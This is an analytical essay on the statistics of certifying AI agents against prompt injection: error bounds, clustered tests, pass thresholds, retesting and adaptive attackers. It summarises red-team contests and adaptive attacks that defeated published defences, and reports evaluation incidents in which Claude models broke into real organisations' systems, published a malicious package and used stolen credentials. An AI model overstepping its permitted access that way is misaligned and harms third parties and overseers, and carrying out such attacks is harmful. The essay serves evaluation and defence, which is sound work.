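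The usual method for calculating error bars also fails for small categories. It takes the observed failure rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors. With zero failures, this gives a range of 0% to 0%, whether there were 35 tests or 3,000. With one failure in 35 tests, the range is −2.7% to 8.4%, but an exact calculation puts the 95% upper bound at about 13%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) advises evaluators to avoid this method for small samples. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the method for large samples.

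These bounds assume that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share Se (its sensitivity), n tests are equivalent to n × Se tests with a perfect judge, and the rule becomes 3/(n × Se). With a sensitivity of 80%, the bound for 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the judge caught only 2 failures in 9, as in one batch from the drinks-ordering agent, the bound would be 0.45%. In the multilingual exercise that UK AISI describes, two judge models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of agent runs, but these disagreement rates don't give the models' sensitivity.

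### Why similar tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. If the refund agent ignores an instruction in a delivery note, it will probably also ignore a slightly reworded version, so the second test adds little evidence.

The standard correction from survey statistics needs two numbers. One is m, the number of tests in each group of similar tests. The other is ρ, the correlation between the results of two tests in the same group. It is 0 if one result gives no clue to the other, and 1 if all the tests in a group pass or fail together. For independent tests, the variance of the number of failures in a group is m·p(1 − p). Correlation between pairs of tests multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of tests:

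n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 3,000 clean tests in 150 groups of 20:

| ρ | Effective number of tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,034 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 286 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 2.0% |

At ρ = 0.5, the bound is ten times the one calculated from the headline count. For example, most scenarios might never work against the agent, while a few work in half of their wordings. Twenty wordings would almost certainly expose a vulnerable scenario, so after 150 clean groups, at most about 2% of scenarios can be vulnerable. Since those work half the time, at most about 1% of attacks succeed. Other patterns with the same ρ give a lower bound, so the formula is cautious for rare failures.

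Adding more wordings soon stops helping. However large the group, its effective number of tests never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two when ρ is 0.5. At that value, forty rewordings of one delivery note would count as just under two independent tests. A language model can produce another thousand rewordings with little effort, so a tester can greatly raise the advertised count without learning much more. New scenarios take more work to write, but adding them does lower the bound.

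Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this kind of correction to AI evaluations by using clustered standard errors. Questions about the same passage of text are related in much the same way as different wordings of one attack. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, credits Miller with the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so 3,000 tests with that much clustering would be worth about 333 independent tests.

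The weak point of this calculation is ρ, because tests with no failures give no information about how failures cluster. The 0.5 above is therefore only an illustration. A tester could estimate ρ from an earlier round in which the agent failed, or from weaker agents given the same tests, though those agents may fail in different ways.

Counting runs instead of scenarios can change the upper bound on the attack success rate tenfold, as a test of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on "auto mode", in which an automated check approves or blocks each action instead of asking the user. A third party, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound for each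 model is 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out the same, there were only 72 tests, and the bound is about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two, and readers can work out this range because Anthropic published both the number of scenarios and the number of runs.

On the same scenarios, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review. Those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. The count per scenario would show how strongly the results clustered, which would help in interpreting the zeros.

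The zeros also don't show much about auto mode itself. Without it, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance.

In an older test of browser agents, Anthropic reported about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each result and allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment. If the attacker used all 100, each result covers only about 22 to 32 environments. Thousands of attempts are plenty for comparing a 1.4% attack success rate with an 8% one in those environments, but the environments are a small sample of the web.

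### One attempt and many attempts

A low failure rate per attack can still mean that a successful attack is nearly certain, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, the upper bound from 3,000 clean tests. An attacker then has a 10% chance of getting at least one refund in 100 tries, and a 63% chance in 1,000. A shop that faces 200 attempts a month should expect two or three successes a year, and has a 91% chance of at least one. That's tolerable if the refund tool caps each payout at $100, but probably not if one success exposes the whole customer database.

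ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents. If the platform had passed all 5,835 tests, and each of those agents then faced a single attack of the kind tested, the upper bound would still allow about 1,500 successful attacks.

The developer Simon Willison makes a similar point about an email agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which had withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that AI companies' training against prompt injection was working, but still would not recommend deploying a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in roughly 1,400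 more attempts.

The formula overstates the danger when repeated attempts on one target are not independent, which is often the case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that model, now several generations old, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. Based on the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100.

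This is probably because some cases were much harder to break than others. If attacks never work in half of the scenarios and each attempt in the other half succeeds 9.4% of the time, the average success rate is 4.7%, but even a thousand attempts per scenario would break only half of them. The formula is right for many attackers who each try something new from the tested mix. It overestimates the risk from one attacker who keeps rewording the same attack, unless that attacker learns from each refusal.

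An announcement of a certificate should therefore state whether it gives a rate per attempt or a rate per attacker. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.5's rate was 4.7% per attempt and 63% per attacker.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Some failures are so rare that a few thousand tests would normally miss them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

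These were "capture-the-flag" exercises, not simulated attacks on a customer-service agent. The models had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, they did.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The model then used credentials stolen from one of those systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

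Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a set of 3,000 runs would show no incident about 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester would need about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed.

However, the three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one exercise. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate and lowers the chance that 3,000 runs would show no failures to 88%. But those four runs are hardly independent, since they shared an exercise and a target. The number of failures, like the number of tests, therefore depends on what counts as one.

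BTW Media reasonably objects to using these figures as a failure rate. It calls 141,006 "the scope of a review", since the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date, and warns that a percentage would give false precision. Even if all the runs had been alike, three incidents would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The 94% illustrates how easily 3,000 runs can miss a rare event, but it is not a forecast for any particular agent.

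The count also changed. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Those contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

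Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,000 times lower than the original rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which this kind of failure was much less likely, not because the models had become safer. A tester could lower an agent's overall failure rate in the same way by adding thousands of easy tests.

The same failure was common in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Still, at a 30% failure rate, ten runs of this exercise would have a 97% chance of revealing the problem, while 3,000 runs at the rate in the original review would have a 6% chance. Anthropic's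 tests before release had never included an exercise of this kind.

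## How pass and fail thresholds are set

A pass criterion is the rule that turns the refund agent's 3,000 test results into a single verdict of pass or fail. Several rules are plausible, and an agent that passes under one can easily fail under another.

### One set of results under five rules

Under a "no critical failures" rule, the tester sorts failures by severity and passes the agent if none falls in the highest class. A minimum pass rate applies to each category separately, so an agent might have to pass 95% of the data leakage tests and 95% of the refund tests. A severity-weighted score assigns each failure points for its severity and sets a maximum total for passing. A comparison rule passes any agent that does no worse than its earlier version. The tester can also give no verdict and list the exceptions, or things that went wrong, for the reader to judge.

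A SOC 2 report works much like a list of exceptions. The auditor gives an overall opinion, but it can be favourable even when some controls failed their tests, so the customer has to read the exceptions to find out whether they matter.

The results below are invented. The tester ran the same number of tests in each category last quarter.

| Subject | Tests | Critical | Moderate | Minor | Pass rate | Failures last quarter |
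|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 1,000 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 98.8% | 5 |
| Data leakage | 800 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 99.5% | 8 |
| Harmful outputs | 400 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 99.0% | 8 |
| Out-of-scope outputs | 300 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 92.0% | 30 |
| Hallucinated policies | 500 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 97.0% | 20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 0 | 19 | 40 | 98.0% | 71 |

With some equally invented thresholds, the verdicts are:

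| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No critical failures | Pass | None of the 59 failures is critical |
| At least 95% in every category | Fail | Out-of-scope outputs reached only 92% |
| At most 300 points (critical 100, moderate 10, minor 1) | Pass | 230 points |
| No more failures than last quarter in total | Pass | 59, down from 71 |
| No more failures than last quarter in any category | Fail | 12 unauthorised refunds, up from 5 |
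| List of exceptions | None | The buyer reads about all 59 |

Reclassifying one failure would change two of these verdicts. Suppose one of the two moderate leaks had exposed a customer's home address, which this shop classes as critical. The agent would then have a critical failure, and its score would rise to 320 points, over the limit. The pass rate for data leakage would stay at 99.5%, because a pass rate counts a leaked address the same as a leaked order number.

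Minimum pass rates are also too easy to meet in categories with few tests. An agent that fails one of 35 tests has a pass rate of 97%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 13%. A stricter rule would limit this upper bound, so testers would have to run enough tests in each category.

A weighted score lets a company make up for a severe failure with trivial repairs. At 320 points, the shop could fix 20 of the 24 off-topic answers, get back to 300 and pass with the address leak unfixed. The weights are also arbitrary. If a moderate failure added 15 points instead of 10, the original results would score 325 and fail.

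Measuring failures in money makes a threshold less arbitrary. In the Security & GRC Decoded podcast episode *The Trust Gap in AI*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that thousands of simulations let an insurer estimate the distribution of losses. For example, 12 refunds of $60 in 1,000 attacks cost the shop an average of 72 cents per attack. One leak in 800 attacks would average $6.25 per attack if it cost $5,000 to clean up, but someone has to estimate that cleanup cost.

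Chance alone can change the result under a comparison rule. If the agent hadn't changed, 17 refund failures would still split 12 to 5, or more unevenly in the same direction, about 7% of the time. The rule also sets no fixed limit on failures, so an agent that failed half its tests last quarter can pass by failing slightly fewer. Comparison rules are best suited to checking software updates. *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry from Fini, which sells customer-service agents, describes running the same attack prompts against every release and logging each failure.

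A list of exceptions avoids all these problems by leaving them to the buyer. That probably works for a bank with a security team but not for the owner of a small shop. AIUC's suggestions to the Financial Stability Board for documenting high-risk systems include giving exceptions expiry dates, which is useful because it stops an unfixed weakness from staying on the list for ever.

### What AIUC has published about passing

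AIUC doesn't appear to have published a numeric pass mark for AIUC-1. AIUC's staff didn't give one on the podcast, and neither did the auditor Schellman in its account of the process. The requirements and controls that AIUC sent to the Board in July 2026 cover who does the testing, how often, and what records to keep. They leave severity grading to the company and recommend repair deadlines "based on test severity" without giving any. AIUC keeps the evidence items for each control in a separate online catalogue, which may contain more detail.

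Limebear mentions pass and fail rates for each risk category and writes that companies receive the certificate "upon passing", but doesn't specify the required rate. Harvey announced that it had "passed with zero critical failures" but didn't define "critical". These accounts are compatible. The rates may go into the audit report while critical failures decide the verdict, but it's equally possible that Harvey picked the most flattering fact from a longer list of results.

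Requirement E004, which covers the changes to an agent that need formal approval, does include a percentage. One of its examples is a change that moves performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. That is far too coarse for a safety threshold. An update that raised the refund agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 1% would lower its pass rate by less than one percentage point.

David Meyer, who works on certification at AIUC, said on the podcast that AIUC runs enough prompts to achieve "statistical significance". To work out how many prompts that takes, a tester has to first decide what failure rate to look for and what risk of error to accept. AIUC has presumably made those choices, and publishing them would explain much of how it sets the threshold.

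Dattani argued on the same podcast that AIUC-1 defines the evidence that would settle whether a company has met it, while broader frameworks, such as NIST's, don't. That seems fair for a policy or a configuration, because a buyer can look up the control and check it, but for the technical tests a buyer would also need to know the pass mark.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), a public entry for a sales-coaching product, gives the AIUC-1 version and the entry date, but no test counts, pass rates or severities. The same organisation's draft benchmark for agents sets a points threshold for each of its 143 tests. According to Meyer, the certificate holder's AIUC-1 audit report is about a hundred pages long and includes the test results.

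### Who decides what is critical

Under a no-critical-failures rule, whether an agent passes depends mostly on how "critical" is defined. There's a good case for letting the definition vary with how the agent is used. Microsoft's (2023) scheme for grading vulnerabilities in AI systems ties the severity of some manipulated responses to how the particular product uses them. Meyer gave a similar example. A leak of one customer's data to another is usually extremely serious, but it may matter less if only a company's own staff use the agent.

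The same jailbreak could reasonably be rated critical at a bank and minor in a recipe app, so "zero critical failures" can describe quite different results at two companies. A company that wants the certificate also has a reason to define "critical" narrowly. If a shop reserved the term for leaks of more than 100 addresses, its agent could leak one address in every test and still pass.

A tester can limit this by agreeing the definitions, with examples, before the first run and printing them next to the result. AIUC told the Board that an institution assessing how much a use of AI matters should weigh the agent's authority over transactions, its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. Those factors would also be a reasonable starting point for rating severity. For example, giving an address to a stranger would be more severe than a wrong $60 refund, because the shop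 can absorb the refund but can't undo the disclosure.

Testers also need a rule for blocked attempts. If an agent tries to issue a $900 refund and the refund tool rejects it, one tester may record a critical failure and another a pass. AIUC proposed a separate term, "near miss", for an event that could have become an incident if not for a working control or some other lucky circumstance. Counting near misses separately would let the agent pass while showing the buyer that its safety depended on the refund tool.

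Microsoft's scheme also defines a vulnerability more strictly. For altered inputs that make a system give wrong answers, mainly a problem for decision-making systems, it requires that the alteration "consistently" produce the error and that the result have a demonstrable effect on security. This standard is sensible for bug reports, since engineers need something they can reproduce, but it would be a poor one for certifying an agent, because an attack that works on one run in 20 is useful to anyone who can try it 20 times.

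### Certifying a bad agent and failing a good one

Manufacturers have long faced a version of this problem. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Regulators can also act on sampling results. US federal regulations allow the regulator to suspend the certificate for an engine family that fails production-line testing (eCFR, *What happens if an engine family fails the production-line testing requirements?*).

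When testing an AI agent, the tester samples attacks instead of engines, and the "batch" is every attack the agent might face. Meyer said AIUC chooses a distribution of scenarios that it considers representative of what the agent encounters in production.

Any such rule can go wrong in two ways. It can certify a bad agent, or it can fail a good one. To work out how often, someone has to put numbers on "good" and "bad". Suppose the shop considers a critical failure rate of 0.01% good and 0.1% bad, and that all the tests are independent and could each reveal a critical failure. The first row of this table gives the chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, (1 − p)^3,000, and the other two show what happens if the tester allows some failures but runs more tests:

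| Rule | Agent at 0.01% passes | Agent at 0.05% passes | Agent at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests, no failures | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 4,750 tests, at most one failure | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 6,300 tests, at most two failures | 97% | 39% | 5% |

The zero-failure rule usually rejects the bad agent, but it also rejects the good one about a quarter of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 tests rejects the bad agent just as often and almost always passes the good one. However, this plan requires twice as many tests, and the announcement of a pass may have to mention two critical failures, which companies would be reluctant to publish. The middle agent also passes more often, so an organization that considers a 0.05% failure rate unacceptable would need a different plan.

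The tester could allow two failures when judging the agent and still require the company to fix every critical failure before it gets the certificate.

A zero-failure rule also gets harder to pass as the number of tests grows, which gives a company that wants to pass a reason to ask for fewer tests. The agent with a 0.05% failure rate would have a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests but only a 5% chance of passing 5,835, the number ElevenLabs reported.

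The rule is much more lenient when many of the tests are similar. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 150 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the agent is vulnerable to 0.2% of all possible scenarios, with attacks succeeding in half of the wordings of each. Its failure rate is 0.1%, the same as the bad agent's. But it passes if the 150 scenarios include none that it is vulnerable to, and the chance of that is 0.998^150, or 74%, compared with the bad agent's 5% chance of passing in the table.

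Whether an agent passes also depends on how strong the attacks are. TELUS Digital, which sells testing software called Fortify, claims that version 15.1 finds about nine times as many critical failures as before on identical combinations of attacks. It attributes this to somewhat more harmful attacks and a better attack generator, which follows its instructions 76.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. This is the vendor's own figure, but even a smaller increase would matter under a rule that allows no failures. If the new version would find nine critical failures in an agent on average, the old one would find one on average. The agent would then have about a 37% chance of passing with the old version but would almost certainly fail with the new one.

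### Repairing the agent and testing it again

A company that fails usually gets to fix the problem. Fin lists the outcome of AIUC-1's technical evaluations as vulnerabilities "identified and mitigated", and the final report and certificate come afterwards. Mindgard says a company succeeds if its controls withstand the attacks or if it repairs and retests the weaknesses, but notes that AIUC publishes no procedure for remediation. "Zero critical failures" could therefore describe the first round of tests or the last, and Harvey's announcement doesn't specify which.

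A retest that only repeats the original tests can't show whether a fix stops other versions of the attack. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a delivery note, trying 40 wordings, and one gets the agent to issue a refund. The shop adds a filter that blocks that exact wording, and the tester reruns the same 40. The agent passes, but an attacker who changes two words may still get the refund.

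The company may be able to pass a retest without adding a filter. If an attack works on one run in five, an unchanged agent will pass a single rerun 80% of the time.

Fresh tests are better, but repeated attempts still help an agent that hasn't improved. The agent with a 0.05% critical failure rate has a 22% chance of passing one round of 3,000 tests. Over three fresh rounds with no real repair in between, its chance of passing at least once is

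1 − (1 − 0.22)^3 ≈ 53%

Retesting an agent until it passes raises the chance that a bad agent gets through. Suppose a pass requires no failures in a round of 3,000 tests. An agent that fails 0.1% of tests has a 5% chance of passing one round, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. An agent that fails 0.05% of tests has a 92% chance of passing at least one of ten. A tester can correct for this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and making each one longer. To keep the 0.1% agent's overall chance at 5% across three rounds, each round needs about 4,100 tests.

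Allowing repair is still sensible. Testing is meant to make the agent safer, and a company that could never recover from a failure would have a strong incentive to hide its agent's weaknesses from the tester. A real repair also makes the agent more likely to pass. If the shop cuts its agent's failure rate from 0.05% to 0.01%, the chance of passing the next round of 3,000 new tests rises from 22% to 74%.

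The tester should therefore test the repair with attacks that the company hasn't seen. For the delivery-note problem, the tester could write new scenarios that plant instructions in notes, order comments and product reviews. If 300 independent tests of this kind all came back clean, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks at 1%. The tester should also rerun the old tests, but only to check whether the new filter has broken something else.

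Practice rounds don't cause the same problem as long as the official tests stay unseen. Mindgard, which sells software for continuous testing, advises companies to test between official rounds so that they "fail privately" and have time to fix what they find. This is good advice if it leads to a better agent, but practice is less reassuring when the official test reuses a fixed set of prompts. A tester could keep a fixed set for comparing versions and base the verdict on new prompts.

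UMass Chan Medical School has written rules of this kind for its AI Assurance Lab, which assesses clinical AI systems. The lab sets its criteria in advance. Applicants may address the deficiencies the lab finds and request further tests, and the lab decides how to evaluate the changes. They may also check a draft report for factual errors about their system and the test conditions, but they can't change the criteria or control the ratings.

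The first-round result is often the most informative number in the report for a buyer, because the company hadn't yet seen the tests. If the refund agent failed 40 tests in the first round and none in the second, the buyer should ask whether the second round used new tests.

### Passing by refusing everything

An agent that refuses every request would pass all the attack tests above but would also refuse valid refunds, so an audit needs a minimum for useful work as well as a limit on failures.

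Less extreme versions of this are a more realistic worry. After a failed round, the quickest repair is often to make the agent more cautious, for example by sending every order with an unusual delivery note to a human. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 honest requests and 200 attacks a month, and 1% of the attacks succeed, so it pays two bad refunds of at most $100 each. A filter that stops both saves the shop at most $200 a month. If the filter also blocks 1% of honest requests, it turns away 100 customers, and if it blocks 10%, it turns away 1,000.

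None of AIUC-1's six requirements for third-party testing covers whether the agent completes legitimate jobs. Under other parts of the standard, companies "may" check their input filters for false positives, and their defences against scraping should avoid blocking trusted users. Cursor's test set also included benign scenarios, so AIUC evidently tests legitimate use at least sometimes.

A certifier has reason to measure an agent's usefulness as well as its resistance to attacks, because a company could run the attack tests with strict settings and sell the agent with looser ones. Customers would probably soon stop paying for an agent that refuses everything, but they might not object to a useful agent whose certificate describes a different configuration. Running honest requests and attacks in the same round, on the same settings, makes this harder for the company to do.

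The shop's criterion might then be no critical failures and at least 95% of legitimate jobs completed. The legitimate jobs have to include awkward ones, such as a $99 refund on an order that is 29 days old, or a genuine delivery note asking the driver to leave the parcel with a neighbour, because almost any agent can tell a polite customer when a parcel will arrive. With 500 such jobs, the margin of error on a 95% completion rate is about two percentage points, so measuring completion takes far fewer tests than measuring rare failures.

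### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that depend on harm

If every agent had to meet the same threshold, a buyer comparing two customer-service agents would know that neither company had negotiated a lower one. Dattani said AIUC wants to avoid what he sees as the fate of SOC 2, a standard "hollowed out" over time and inconsistently applied. A published number would help because it is harder to weaken than a judgment.

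The law makes some limits absolute. Fini gives the example of agents that place calls. US rules on telephone marketing allow calls only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time, and a company can't defend a midnight call by pointing to a 99.9% pass rate. A test can't prove that an agent will never call at midnight, so it is better to have the dialling software block calls outside those hours.

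However, the same failure rate can be tolerable in one agent and disastrous in another. Suppose the shop faces 200 attempts a month, or 2,400 a year, and the refund tool caps each loss at $100. If the owner can live with losing $500 a year, the tolerable failure rate is

500 / (2,400 × 100) ≈ 0.2%

which takes about 1,440 clean tests to support. Now take a company whose agent can wire $100,000 at a time. It faces as many attempts and can live with losing $50,000 a year. Its tolerable rate is 0.02%, and it needs 14,400 clean tests. A fixed threshold of 0.1% would be stricter than necessary for the shop and five times too lax for the other company.

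Testing stops being practical when the tolerable rate of successful attacks is very low. Suppose one successful attack would expose the shop's whole customer database, and the owner will accept only a 1% chance of that per year. The tolerable rate is then about one success in 240,000 attempts, and supporting it would take 720,000 independent clean tests. It would be much less work to stop the agent from reading more than one customer's record at a time, and then test that limit.

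A variable threshold requires someone to estimate the harm, and a company that guesses low gets an easier test. The estimate also applies to only one deployment, while a certified product may have thousands of customers. For example, the same voice agent may book haircuts for one business and take card payments for another.

In its advice to the Board, AIUC recommended common factors for assessing how much a use of AI matters "while avoiding universal numerical thresholds", which leaves more to judgment. That's reasonable for a bank if it can see the results by category and severity and apply its own limit to them, which a badge alone doesn't allow.

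The two approaches can be combined. A certifier could set a fixed minimum that every agent must meet, and each buyer could set a stricter limit for the harms that matter most to its business. A buyer could also approve an agent with limits. AIUC's list of possible statuses for a system includes "conditionally approved" and "restricted", so the shop could let its agent issue refunds of up to $50 and have an employee approve the rest.

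## Whether a pass holds against attackers who adapt

All of the pass criteria above use results from attacks that the tester chose. To rely on a pass, a buyer has to infer that the agent will also resist attacks chosen by somebody else.

A pass predicts how an agent will handle real attacks only if those attacks resemble the ones in the test. An inspector who samples factory goods can meet the equivalent condition with little effort. If 3,000 kettles picked at random all have working thermostats, faulty ones are probably rare in the rest of the batch, because faults don't move to the kettles that the inspector skipped. But an adaptive attacker studies the agent's defences and changes the attack until it works, in effect searching for attacks that the test left out.

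In symbols, let q(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against the refund agent, and T(a) the share of tests that use it. The test estimates the average

Σ T(a) · q(a)

In use, the success rate is Σ A(a) · q(a), where A(a) is the share of real attacks that use a. This equals the success rate in testing if real attackers use the tester's mix. But an attacker who keeps searching drops whatever failed and repeats whatever worked, so the rate rises towards the highest q(a) the attacker can find, which can be very high even when the average in testing is low.

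Suppose one possible delivery note in 10,000 always produces an unauthorised refund and the others never do. The agent would probably pass 3,000 tests with randomly chosen notes, and the tester could correctly report a very low failure rate for notes chosen that way. But an attacker who finds a note that works can get a refund every time. Finding one by random guessing would take about 10,000 tries on average, so the danger depends on how much better than random an attacker can search. Several groups have measured this since 2025.

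### Testers who adapted their attacks

An early measurement comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). It describes tests in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's setup.

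CAISI also repeated the attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The two experiments used different sets of goals, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the new attacks seem to have raised the success rate more than repetition did.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public contest to attack AI agents, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but participants got every model to commit every kind of violation the contest asked for. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat.

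The researchers then selected 4,700 of the contest's attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. One try produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them on most models. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a hard test while the attacks are new.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team tuned its attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model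 trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71% of attacks.

Results for MELON, one of the 12 defences, give a rough measure of how much attackers gain from knowing how a defence works. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and the same kind of attacker with full knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but MELON usually failed even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

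These figures don't predict what an ordinary shop would face. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. Against the filters, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each try, which a customer in a chat window wouldn't see. But a certifier who had relied on the inventors' own tests would have passed most of the 12 defences.

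### How far resistance has improved

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones resist known attacks much better.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke every model at least once, but they broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The results are a clear change from the spring contest, although the two contests aren't directly comparable. Attacking was harder in the later one because an attack also had to stay hidden from the user, but easier because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

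The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That growth would have slowed if participants had been running out of attacks that worked.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show further progress in 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic retired the benchmark built from the first contest because Claude models had nearly saturated it. Its replacement has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.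 A commentator's review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, found that resistance to prompt injection had improved again.

OpenAI has automated part of the work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then used the attacking model to harden GPT-5.6.

Adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the attacks that succeeded changed in response to refusals.

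*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison between reused and adaptive attacks. DeepMind's recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's contests. In the adaptive test, 16 copies of an attacking model worked on each of 100 scenarios, shared notes on what had failed, and had 320 tries between them for each scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320.

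Two weaker models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, also attacked Gemini 4 Argon, and neither broke it in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries per scenario. Each attacker therefore failed about 15,000 times, well over twice the number of tests that ElevenLabs reported. If a tester treated those attempts as independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.02% per attempt. But a stronger attacker with the same number of tries broke 13 of the 100 scenarios. A large count of failed attacks can therefore depend as much on the attacker as on the agent.

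Kurakin and colleagues tested the model without the filters that Google normally puts around it, which made the test harder. Their attacker also tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's job, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring session. A model that takes such actions might still refuse a plainly criminal instruction. The result is therefore evidence of whether the model ignores instructions from the wrong source, and it probably overstates how often an attacker could get the finished product to do something harmful.

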